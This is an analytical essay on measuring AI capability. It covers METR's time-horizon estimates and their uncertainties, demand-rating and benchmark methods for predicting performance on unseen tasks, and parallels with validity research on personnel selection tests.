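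The formula shows the reason for the warning. A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 should still solve a 30-hour task 37% of the time, and METR had no longer tasks to test it on. METR could not observe the part of the curve where success falls towards zero, so it had to infer the horizon from the assumed shape of the curve and from results on much shorter tasks. Researchers who follow METR's rule have to leave the strongest models out of their trends, as *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does when it projects when AI will reach tasks that take a working month or year.

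METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. It covers abilities that matter for automating AI research, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure". The new test includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. The main result, as summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), is that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

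However, most of the human times in the new test are estimates. Few people will do a timed, week-long task several times, and METR would have to pay all of them. So METR extended the scale to longer tasks partly by giving up some of the direct timing that made it attractive.

The update also includes tasks that require judgment and have no answer a program can check. In one, the models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated the best recent work on evaluation design, by models such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". There are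 too few of these tasks to establish a rate of progress, and such ratings cannot be converted into hours. The update does not rest on time horizons alone, because Kinniment and colleagues also fitted a further model, called MCI, whose method they describe in an appendix.

In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models perform worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. According to Faisal, the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons for real work. He got nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long. METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and judging by these figures, that difference seems to matter more than the uncertainty shown by the error bars.

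### How far to trust a single horizon

The error bars are wide as well. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples from the existing task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample, and measures how much the horizon varies. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so a sample with easier tasks raises every model's horizon.

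The choice of tasks is the largest source of error, and a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When Alexander Barry of METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. He found that most of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks in which the AI has to make a program perform as well as possible, which this model is particularly good at. Training on the public tasks could also have raised the original estimate, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

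The shape of the curve can also make a better record produce a shorter horizon. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. The logistic curve assigns a very low probability to failure on very easy tasks, so fitting even a few such failures makes it shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR had also mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow and inflated some recent horizons. Correcting this in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

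The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours could therefore easily take ten hours or 160. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest recorded times, because overestimation helps put a task in that group. Barry's best guess is that correcting for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

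Other biases make the horizons too short. METR mostly ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. It also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two experts, which shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time still changed by less than 10% in every variation.

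The trend is more robust than the horizons themselves because it depends only on ratios. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors in task length change the trend only if the proportional error differs between short and long tasks. For example, if horizons appear to rise from one hour to 16 in 16 months, they have doubled four times, once every four months. But if the one-hour tasks do take an hour and the 16-hour tasks take only eight, horizons have doubled only three times, once every 5.3 months.

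ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger experts to the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones. Kwa thinks that even errors related to task length would not change the long-run trend much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. This argument is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for the past year or so, which depends mostly on the longest tasks. Kwa mentions a colleague's concern that errors in those tasks' estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

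A reliable past trend is also not enough to predict future growth. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's version 1.1 data. The models fitted equally well and showed similar past growth, but their predictions differed widely.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

All these estimates assume that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's results for 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI take any smooth shape in which longer tasks did not become easier on average. The resulting curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range. But it was almost flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was only slightly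 harder for the AIs than a typical two-minute one.

If the stretch were completely flat, an AI that solved 49% of its tasks would have a horizon of two minutes or less, and one that solved 51% would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes. The chart would show a fifteenfold leap despite almost no improvement. The real stretch is not quite flat, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

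Their curve also predicted success better than the straight line on families of tasks left out of the fit. It did better on all 12 of their accuracy measures, but the gain came largely from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly of GPT-4's era. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest AIs, so the finding does little to change the horizons of today's models. It matters more as a warning about the new, longer tasks, because going from 40 hours to 80 may not add the same difficulty as going from four to eight, and the line could turn flat or steep again.

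In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, where one degree is always the same difference in heat. If that is right, the claim that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months describes the tasks AI can do but not how quickly its capability is growing. Forecasters can still use the trend to estimate when AI will manage month-long software projects, but not to tell whether growth in its capability is speeding up.

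### Tasks of the same length

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR checked this for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder.

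GPT-5's six attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed on about two thirds of the tasks. If each attempt had been a coin toss, this would have happened only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset, where 83% of the sets of attempts were unanimous. A version of METR's model that treats attempts as independent predicts about 60%, including the sets on tasks far above or below an AI's horizon.

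Many of the outcomes must therefore depend on something other than length, perhaps knowledge that the model lacks or a step that it always gets wrong. Cotra gives a similar breakdown for Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The model solved four reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five.

The difference affects how much a user gains by letting the AI try again. Suppose the user can recognise a correct solution. If every attempt at every task has an even chance of success, a second attempt raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. If the tasks divide into thirds as GPT-5's did, with an even chance in the mixed group, a second attempt raises it only to 58%, and further attempts can never bring it above 67%. A firm whose two-hour tasks all resemble the ones the AI always solves would see no failures, and could reasonably conclude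 that the published horizon was far too low.

A success curve that falls with task length may not show researchers how AI agents fail. The agent may have some risk of going wrong in every hour of work, so that longer tasks give it more opportunities to fail, or the curve may come from a mix of tasks that the agent can and cannot do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that horizon curves alone cannot identify how the risk of failure changes during a task, but that repeated runs of the same task can, given some assumptions about how difficulty varies.

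### One scale, or one part of a profile

METR tests AI on whole pieces of work and describes the result in terms of that work, as a task-oriented evaluator would. Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon without mentioning capabilities, as the task length at which an AI's average success rate over some population of tasks falls to 50%. This definition works even if no single task has a 50% chance of success, because it depends only on the average.

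But METR's calculation has the form of a capability measure. As in ADeLe, every task is rated in advance, and the result is the level at which a fitted curve passes 50%. The horizon should also meet Burden's criterion by staying roughly the same if METR added 50 more 20-hour tasks. People mostly use horizons to judge what AI will be able to do next, on work outside the test.

Nguyen and Fithian call the general method "capability anchoring": estimating a latent ability, then expressing it in units that people understand. The Lexile system for reading does something similar. The Epoch Capabilities Index differs mainly in that its units mean nothing outside the index. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability on a single latent scale and stretched that scale to match METR's, the results almost coincided with the published horizons (R² = 0.996). The horizons they had calculated from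 their own, better-fitting curve matched less closely. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring this underlying ability more accurately than it measures time. But their comparison doesn't show that one ability is enough to describe an AI, because both sets of figures assume a single number for each AI.

The ADeLe Team thinks a time horizon resembles only one of its 18 scales, the one for volume, which also uses the logarithm of human time. The horizon would then be one entry in a profile, which would explain why it leaves so much out. For example, one two-hour task can demand specialised knowledge while another demands a lot of attention. An AI that is strong in attention but weak in that kind of knowledge would always fail the first task and always solve the second. GPT-5 showed this pattern of consistent success or failure on many of its tasks.

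Task length does not correspond exactly to volume, since METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain a lot of separate work. The thousand maths problems would score high on volume but have a length of one hour. In METR's tasks, a longer working time probably goes with more planning, more knowledge and more opportunities to go wrong. If so, human time summarises several demands that happen to rise together in software work. This would explain why it predicts success so well there, and why horizons for other kinds of work can differ by orders of magnitude, since the demands may not rise together in the same way elsewhere.

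The time horizon is best understood as a one-dimensional capability scale, built from a sample of tasks in one broad area. Whether it needs the assumptions of capability-oriented evaluation depends on the claim being made. An evaluator needs only a fair sample of tasks to claim that a model completes about half of the software tasks that take an expert two hours. The claim that the model can do "two hours' worth of work" requires length to stand for everything else that makes work difficult, and the results for GPT-5 count against that even within METR's own tests. An evaluator could keep the scale in hours and cover the other sources of difficulty by rating the same 228 tasks on the ADeLe scales. If those ratings separated the tasks that GPT-5 always solved from the ones it always failed, they would show what a profile adds to the horizon.

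## Which approach predicts performance on unseen tasks

Suppose a firm has tested an AI system on 200 of its supplier contracts and wants to know what else the system can handle. The firm might want to use it for next month's supplier contracts (new items), for leases (a new task), or for booking shipments through a freight company's website (a new kind of work). A method that predicts performance well in one of these cases may predict it badly in the others.

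Task-oriented evaluation on supplier contracts, taken strictly, predicts only what share of next month's supplier contracts the system will handle correctly, not which ones. To predict results on leases, the evaluator has to test some leases or argue that they are much like supplier contracts. With capability-oriented evaluation using demand scales, an evaluator who has the system's results on a set of rated items should be able to rate any lease and estimate the chance that the system will handle it correctly.

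Capability indices and factors can fill in a model's missing score on a benchmark if the model has other scores and other models have scores on that benchmark, but they can't predict anything about a benchmark on which no model has a score. Zhou and colleagues note that the factor analyses by Burnell and colleagues and by Ilić and Gignac allow only a qualitative guess about a new task. Observational scaling laws, a related method, link scores to the computing power used in training. They can predict a new model's total score, but only on a benchmark already in the data. The linear logistic test model, which psychologists have had since the 1970s, works for new items because it calculates an item's difficulty from its demands. However, it gives each test-taker only one ability.

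### New items, new tasks and new benchmarks

To test how well ADeLe's demand ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of their 15 models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest used an item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model would solve the item. For comparison, they trained two predictors on the text of the questions. One turned the words into lists of numbers, averaged them, and passed the result to a random forest. The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

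They measured accuracy mainly by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For new items, they trained on nine tenths of the battery and predicted the remaining tenth, rotating until they had covered every item. For new tasks, they withheld whole tasks from the 63, and for new benchmarks, whole benchmarks from the 20. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

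| Withheld from training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Averaged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The fine-tuned Llama did as well as the demand ratings on new items, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the demand-based predictor took four seconds on an ordinary processor once the ratings existed. The ratings also predicted better than the fine-tuned Llama as the test data became less like the training data. On unseen benchmarks, the predictor that averaged words did worse than guessing. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, which means it tended to give higher chances of success to the items that GPT-4o failed. It had presumably learned which words go with hard questions in the training benchmarks, and the association didn't hold elsewhere.

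The AUROC measures only ranking. A buyer also needs accurate probabilities, so that the system succeeds on about 70% of the items given a 70% chance. Zhou and colleagues measured the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, and found about one percentage point for new items, two for unseen tasks and four for unseen benchmarks. A predictor can rank items better than another but have a larger gap. On unseen benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues report in the preprint an AUROC of 0.83 and a gap of 5.8 points for GPT-4o, compared with 0.71 and 1.5 points for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. These gaps are averages over many benchmarks. A predictor that overestimates success by 15 points on one benchmark and underestimates it by 15 points on another can still have a small average gap, but its predictions could be far off for a firm whose work resembles either benchmark.

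### How strong the comparison was

Zhou and colleagues compare the ratings with a model's average score, which they call the natural baseline in current practice. GPT-4o solved 71% of the battery. An evaluator who knows only this score has to give every item a 71% chance of being solved, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

This understates what task-oriented evaluation can do, because a competent evaluator would keep a separate average for each benchmark. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 27% on the chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. If the 20 benchmarks were all the same size, using each one's average as the prediction for its items would give an AUROC of about 0.81. The demand ratings reached 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items, so they carry information about which items within a benchmark are hard, but separate averages would provide most of that predictive power without any rubrics. An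 unseen benchmark has no average to use, so the ratings' AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o is a real advantage there.

The results are good evidence that the ratings describe something about items that matters to language models, but weaker evidence that one level per capability sums up a model. Each predictor learned directly from thousands of a model's successes and failures which combinations of ratings tend to go with failure, without using the model's 18 capability levels. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues say that one could also predict success by comparing a model's capability profile with an item's demands, but that a trained predictor is the better option.

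These results are even weaker evidence for 18 separate capabilities. Zhou and colleagues report that the six most useful ratings predict about as well as all 19. They also attribute an important share of the predictability to atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is a capability. The choice of ratings does matter, though. The full set predicted better than Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require, and better than a scheme that sorts requests to language models by type.

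### Why prediction gets worse on unseen benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the drop to 0.75. The first is that the 20 benchmarks thinly cover the possible combinations of demands. A random forest estimates results on a new item from training items with similar ratings, so it has little relevant data when there are none. The chemistry benchmark, for example, requires much more spatial reasoning and verbal expression than most of the others. When it is withheld from training, the forest has to predict results on it from items that seldom make those demands. Zhou and colleagues expect that a battery with better coverage would make prediction as good on new benchmarks as on new items, but they have not tested this.

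The other reason is that the battery had too few very hard items, so there were few clear failures to show where the best models' limits lay. Consistent with this, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for the reasoning models from unseen tasks to unseen benchmarks, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models.

Because of that pattern, the 0.75 may not apply to current models. The 15 models tested ranged from Babbage-002, which solved 10% of the battery, to o1, which solved 84%. Developers have since released several generations of much stronger models, most of which reason at length as o1 does. The closest guide to their predictability is the 0.71 for o1, and the figure could well be lower for a model that fails almost nothing on the same battery. Harder items might restore predictability without any change to the method, but somebody would have to write and rate new items each time models could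 solve nearly all the old ones.

Every task in the battery, including those in the unseen benchmarks, is a written question with one correct answer. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long passages of text or have several valid answers, to make automatic grading reliable. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how well the ratings carry over from law-school questions to date puzzles, but it doesn't test whether they carry over to a different kind of work, such as writing a discharge letter or a stage plan.

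### Predicting economic benchmarks from the rest of a leaderboard

Zhu tested whether economic benchmarks, which are built to resemble paid work, measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Zhu took the data from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. They cover 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks are economic. One tests jobs done at a computer's command line, two test an agent serving simulated customers (in one case, a bank's), and the fourth is GDPval. The other eight cover areas such as science questions, research coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before collecting the data.

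Parallel analysis kept a single factor, with or without an adjustment for release date, contrary to the hypothesis that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor after the adjustment. In the unadjusted data, a second factor accounted for as much variance as 0.91 average benchmarks, below the 1.57 needed to beat random tables of the same size. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, but a test of hard coding tasks and a test of broad knowledge loaded on it too, and the three factors were closely correlated.

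Zhu then predicted the models' scores on each benchmark from their scores on the other eleven. For the economic benchmarks, the plain average of the other eleven scores explained 77% of the variance, three factors calculated from the same scores explained 81%, and release date and model size alone explained 46%. The gain from using several factors was small but statistically clear, both for the economic group as a whole and for three of its four benchmarks. The gain was slightly larger on average for the eight other benchmarks, so it is not specific to economic work.

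The gain also depends on the prediction method. The 77% and 81% come from ridge regression, a linear method that keeps the weights small, and another linear method gave almost the same result. With two methods based on decision trees, the three factors predicted worse than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks, and the gap was larger than their advantage under ridge regression. Zhu's plan had not specified a method. There is good reason to prefer the linear results, since the tree methods were less accurate throughout and 96 cases is a small sample for them. Still, the advantage is weak evidence for measuring several capabilities instead of one, because it reverses with the choice of method.

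The more striking figure, 77%, supports capability-oriented evaluation in its simplest form, because a model's general standing predicts much of its standing on professional tasks. But the regression still needed GDPval scores. It used those of about four fifths of the configurations to learn how GDPval relates to the other benchmarks, then predicted the scores of the rest, so it predicts how new models will score on a known benchmark. The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other three economic benchmarks. Zhu points out that withholding all four together would have been a sharper test, but did not run it.

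The figure also depends on the wide range of models on the leaderboard. The plain average had a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If a buyer's shortlist of recent models had scores with a standard deviation only 0.6 times the leaderboard's, and the errors stayed the same size, the average would explain only about 38% of the variance within the shortlist, and the three factors about 48%. Predictions for individual models can also be far off. One version of Grok 4.3 scored more than a standard deviation higher on GDPval than its other scores implied, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that scored lower than implied.

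### Cheap work tasks as predictors of expensive ones

Task-oriented evaluators predict results on untested work by testing similar work. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried this with a suite called EconEvals. For 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, they had a language model play a worker with a made-up employer and career, and write requests that would save this worker time. Another model checked that each request was realistic and answerable. They collected 50 requests per occupation and gave them to ten models. A further model judged each answer against a fixed reference model's answer. The researchers estimate that the requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

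Within occupations, the rank correlation between ten models' results on EconEvals and GDPval averaged 0.67. In most cases, the occupation-specific tests matched GDPval's ranking of the models as well as or better than general benchmarks did, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of nine comparisons.

This is the best evidence here that a benchmark's similarity to the work improves prediction beyond what general ability provides, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. With only ten models, a rank correlation of 0.67 in a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than one might expect, because the same ten models appear in all of them. But GDPval has few tasks per occupation, which makes its rankings noisy, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation below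 1. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better than those in EconEvals, because they more often require a finished product, such as a legal brief, rather than help with a step, such as the legal research.

Other results in the same study favour a general measure. Wan and colleagues built 143 small benchmarks from real requests to chatbots, each for one work activity, such as writing computer code or developing teaching materials. One model was clearly ahead of all the others in 37 of the benchmarks, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. Rankings on activities that people already bring to chatbots also agreed closely with rankings on activities that they rarely bring to them, with an average correlation of 0.86. But the gaps between models varied, and were largest on instructing and advising and smallest on keeping records.

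A ranking of models that holds on new tasks is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. Ten models could rank in the same order on two kinds of task while their success rates ranged from 60% to 90% on one and from 2% to 10% on the other.

### When the kind of work changes

METR's comparison of time horizons across several domains shows how far the level can shift. Horizons for visual computer use, in which an AI works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A model with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 72 seconds to three minutes on screen tasks. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, its software results would predict success on 65% of one-hour tasks, but it would succeed on only 3% to 7% of one-hour screen tasks.

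This is strong evidence against using a single score from one domain to predict how well a model will perform in another. Defenders of capability profiles may be right that the models lacked a particular capability, such as visual perception, which a profile would have listed separately. But a profile can predict failure only if it includes the missing capability, and ADeLe could not have predicted these failures. Zhou and colleagues restricted its scales to text, and say that navigation and other modalities still need rubrics. An evaluator who rated a website booking task on the existing scales would find low demands for logic, knowledge and planning, and would confidently predict success.

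A task-oriented evaluator would have avoided the mistake by making no prediction, but would have had to test the system on some bookings. This is easy for a single firm but much harder for a government that wants to know which of a thousand occupations AI will affect next year.

### A test that would decide the matter

None of these studies tested both approaches on the same unseen tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared demand ratings with predictors based on the text of the questions, but not with a small trial on the new benchmark. Zhu compared two ways of summarising scores but did not use demand ratings. Wan and colleagues compared benchmarks with one another.

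A deciding experiment would start with, say, 30 kinds of work not used to build the profiles. People with no stake in either method should choose the kinds of work and, for each one, draw 100 tasks at random from employers' records. The evaluators would then predict how well five current models would do and publish the predictions before anyone ran the models on the tasks. Experts in each occupation would grade the work without knowing which model had produced it.

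The comparison should include at least four predictions. The first would come from a capability profile and the rated demands of the tasks. The second would come from a general index, such as Epoch AI's, converted into a success rate by a rule fixed in advance. The third would be the model's success rate on the most similar work already tested. The fourth would come from a pilot in which each model attempts a few extra tasks of the new kind and the experts grade them. A sensible buyer would run a pilot anyway, and employers face a similar choice between an aptitude test and a job trial.

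The pilot also provides a unit for the comparison. If a model's true success rate is 60%, a pilot of n tasks has a standard error of √(0.24/n). A capability profile whose predictions are typically 10 points off is therefore worth as much as a pilot of 24 tasks:

| Typical error of the profile's prediction | Pilot of equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 6 tasks |
| 10 points | 24 tasks |
| 5 points | 96 tasks |

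Few firms would bother with profiles that predicted only as well as a six-task pilot, since grading six contracts is easy. If profiles predicted as well as a 96-task pilot, they would replace weeks of expert grading for every new use, and the case for capability-oriented evaluation would be very strong. The result may well differ between new tasks in a familiar field and new kinds of work, so the experiment should include both and report them separately. It should also score predictions that combine a profile with a pilot. If a profile and a 24-task pilot were each typically off by 10 points, with unrelated errors, the combined prediction would typically be off by about seven.

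The same data would test Zhou and colleagues' explanation that thin coverage causes the drop on unseen benchmarks. Before running the models, the evaluators could record how many items in the old battery have demands close to those of each new task. If the explanation is right, the profile's errors should be small for tasks with many such items and grow as the items become scarce. Large errors on well-covered tasks would mean that the scales miss something important about those tasks, and adding more items of the same sort would not help.

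With five models, 30 kinds of work and 100 tasks each, the experts would have 15,000 pieces of work to grade. At an hour each, that would take 15,000 hours.

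## What job testing in people found about the same choice

Employers have chosen between testing abilities and sampling work for much longer than AI evaluators have, and they can check their choice against how well the people they hire do the job. Personnel psychologists have published hundreds of such checks. They began arguing over the two methods in the 1960s, when many employers relied on paper-and-pencil tests of intelligence or aptitude.

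### Signs and samples

In 1968, Paul Wernimont and John Campbell complained that psychologists were using tests "as signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Smith, 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*). They wanted tests to be samples of the behaviour itself. A vocabulary test for police recruits is a sign, because the employer assumes that a large vocabulary goes with intelligence and that intelligence goes with good policing. A mock interview with a witness is a sample of police work. Wernimont and Campbell held that past performance best predicts future performance, so an employer should first look for examples of what the job requires in an applicant's work history, and set a work sample if there are none.

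Smith reviews several explanations of why work samples might predict well. Abilities may interact, so adding up separate test scores misses something that matters on the job. A work sample lets abilities combine as they do at work, which avoids the problem Prunty and colleagues had in choosing a rule for pooling margins. It also brings out people's working habits. A less favorable explanation is that work samples pick out applicants with experience, who may not be the most able.

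However, a test that resembles the job does not necessarily predict performance on it. In a 1972 study of maintenance mechanics, scores on four practical tasks, such as repairing a gearbox and aligning a motor, correlated with supervisors' ratings, while none of the paper tests showed a statistically significant correlation. But in a 1971 study of sewing-machine operators, scores on three exercises that closely copied parts of shirt-making had correlations close to zero with the operators' piece-rate earnings (−0.02, −0.06 and −0.08), though earnings may have been a poor measure of skill.

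In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"*, the psychologist McClelland (1973) used the case for samples to attack intelligence testing. He argued that the way to find out whether someone can drive is to give them a driving test. To choose police officers, he would follow some on duty, list what they do, and test applicants on a selection from the list. A defender of intelligence tests had praised one test manual for its 4,096 validity figures. McClelland looked it up and found that almost all of the figures showed how well scores predicted course grades, which depend on similar tests.

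McClelland also thought that a test that truly samples the job doesn't need to be kept secret. Practising for a driving test makes a learner a better driver, whereas practising word analogies may only raise an aptitude score. This argument holds less well for AI, because a model can memorise the answers to published work tasks without getting better at the work.

Some of his evidence was weak. He compared eight straight-A students from his own college with eight who had barely passed, and could not tell the two groups' careers apart 15 to 18 years later. The sample was small, and all sixteen had already got into the same college. He also acknowledged that his proposal could be a lot of work. One project had identified over 50 separate skills for a single type of woodworking apprentice, and at that rate testers would need thousands of tests. He therefore suggested testing some competencies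 that matter across many jobs, such as communication and patience, which is partly a return to measuring capabilities.

### Starting from the task or from the construct

Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, contrasted two ways to design a test in *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (1992; journal article 1994). A task-driven designer picks a task worth doing and then works out how to mark it. A construct-driven designer starts with the knowledge or skill of interest (the construct), asks what behaviour would reveal it, and then looks for tasks that bring out that behaviour. Messick preferred to start from the construct because it guides both the choice of tasks and the marking. Without it, a designer has no principled way to decide whether a well-argued report with clumsy formatting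 deserves a high mark.

His other reasons concern two ways a test can fail. It may leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant, as when a chemistry exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers marks too low for their knowledge of chemistry. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes both as threats to every kind of assessment, including work samples and realistic simulations. Supporters of realistic tests call them "authentic" and "direct". Messick treats "authentic" as a promise that nothing important is missing and "direct" as a promise that nothing irrelevant affects the scores, and he thinks testers must support both with evidence.

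Realistic tasks risk being too easy because their context contains clues, such as the directions to the data in GDPval's full prompts. Whether such clues make a test too easy depends on what the score is meant to describe. A GDPval score fairly describes work from complete instructions, but it overstates professional competence, which includes finding the data.

Messick's preference has limits, because only conclusions that go beyond the sampled tasks need a construct. He accepted that assessors sometimes care about a performance in its own right, and that reading skill does not contaminate a test's scores if the test is only meant to predict success in a job that requires reading.

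### Two validity figures that fell

Personnel psychologists usually measure a test's validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, which is mostly rated by supervisors. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research in an article that became the standard reference. They estimated a validity of 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for tests of general mental ability. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that the higher-scoring of two random applicants will be the better worker about 68% of the time. For 0.51 the figure is 67%, so the two methods were almost equally accurate.

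Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that both figures were much too high. The table gives their estimates for some common methods, with a later update for assessment centres:

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is the better worker (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned, standardised questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
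| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Assessment centre (simulated tasks, mostly for managers) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

Most of the fall for mental ability comes from a correction for range restriction. Suppose a firm tests 100 applicants and hires the 50 with the highest scores. It will see only those 50 at work, and their scores vary much less than the applicants' scores did, with a standard deviation about 60% as large. The correlation between score and performance is lower in such a narrow group than it would be among all 100. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

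r′ = U r / √(1 + (U² − 1) r²)

where r is the correlation among the people hired and U is the applicants' standard deviation divided by that of the people hired, here 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. If r is 0.30, the corrected value r′ is 0.46.

Suppose a second firm hired its staff by interview and later gives them the test to see whether it works. The firm did not choose anyone by test score, so the scores are spread almost as widely as they would be among applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculate that even if the interview and the test correlated at 0.50 and the firm hired only three applicants in ten, the standard deviation of the staff's scores would still be about 90% of the applicants'. This firm's correlation of 0.30 therefore needs little or no correction.

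About four fifths of validity studies are like the second firm's. But researchers who pooled the studies estimated the correction from the minority that resembled the first firm's and applied it to all of them. If every study found a validity of 0.30, correcting them all would give 0.46 overall. Correcting only the fifth that needs it would give 0.2 × 0.46 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.33.

The 0.51 for mental ability came from government studies of an aptitude test that employers had not used for hiring. The raw correlation was 0.28. Correcting for the large error in supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Hunter had no applicants' scores for the second correction, so he substituted those of workers pooled from many occupations and concluded that the spread of scores within a job was only 67% of the spread among applicants. In a later set of 264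 similar studies, the figure was 94%. Sackett and colleagues dropped the range restriction correction and averaged these results with others from Europe, which gave 0.31.

The figure for work samples fell for a different reason. The old figure, 0.54, was based on a 1974 review. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with a 2005 analysis of 54 studies. The raw correlation in that analysis was 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for errors in the performance measures. Neither Sackett's team nor the 2005 team corrected for range restriction, because 53 of the studies had tested current employees.

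Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, criticise the decision not to correct studies of current employees, because the range of those employees' scores can be restricted too. In a follow-up article, Sackett and colleagues agree that this can happen, but say it requires a correlation above 0.70 between the test and the original hiring method, at firms that hired no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met these conditions. Their view fits an older finding by Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) that correlations were lower when the employer used the test to hire people than when it did not, as one would expect if range restriction mattered mainly when the test was used for hiring.

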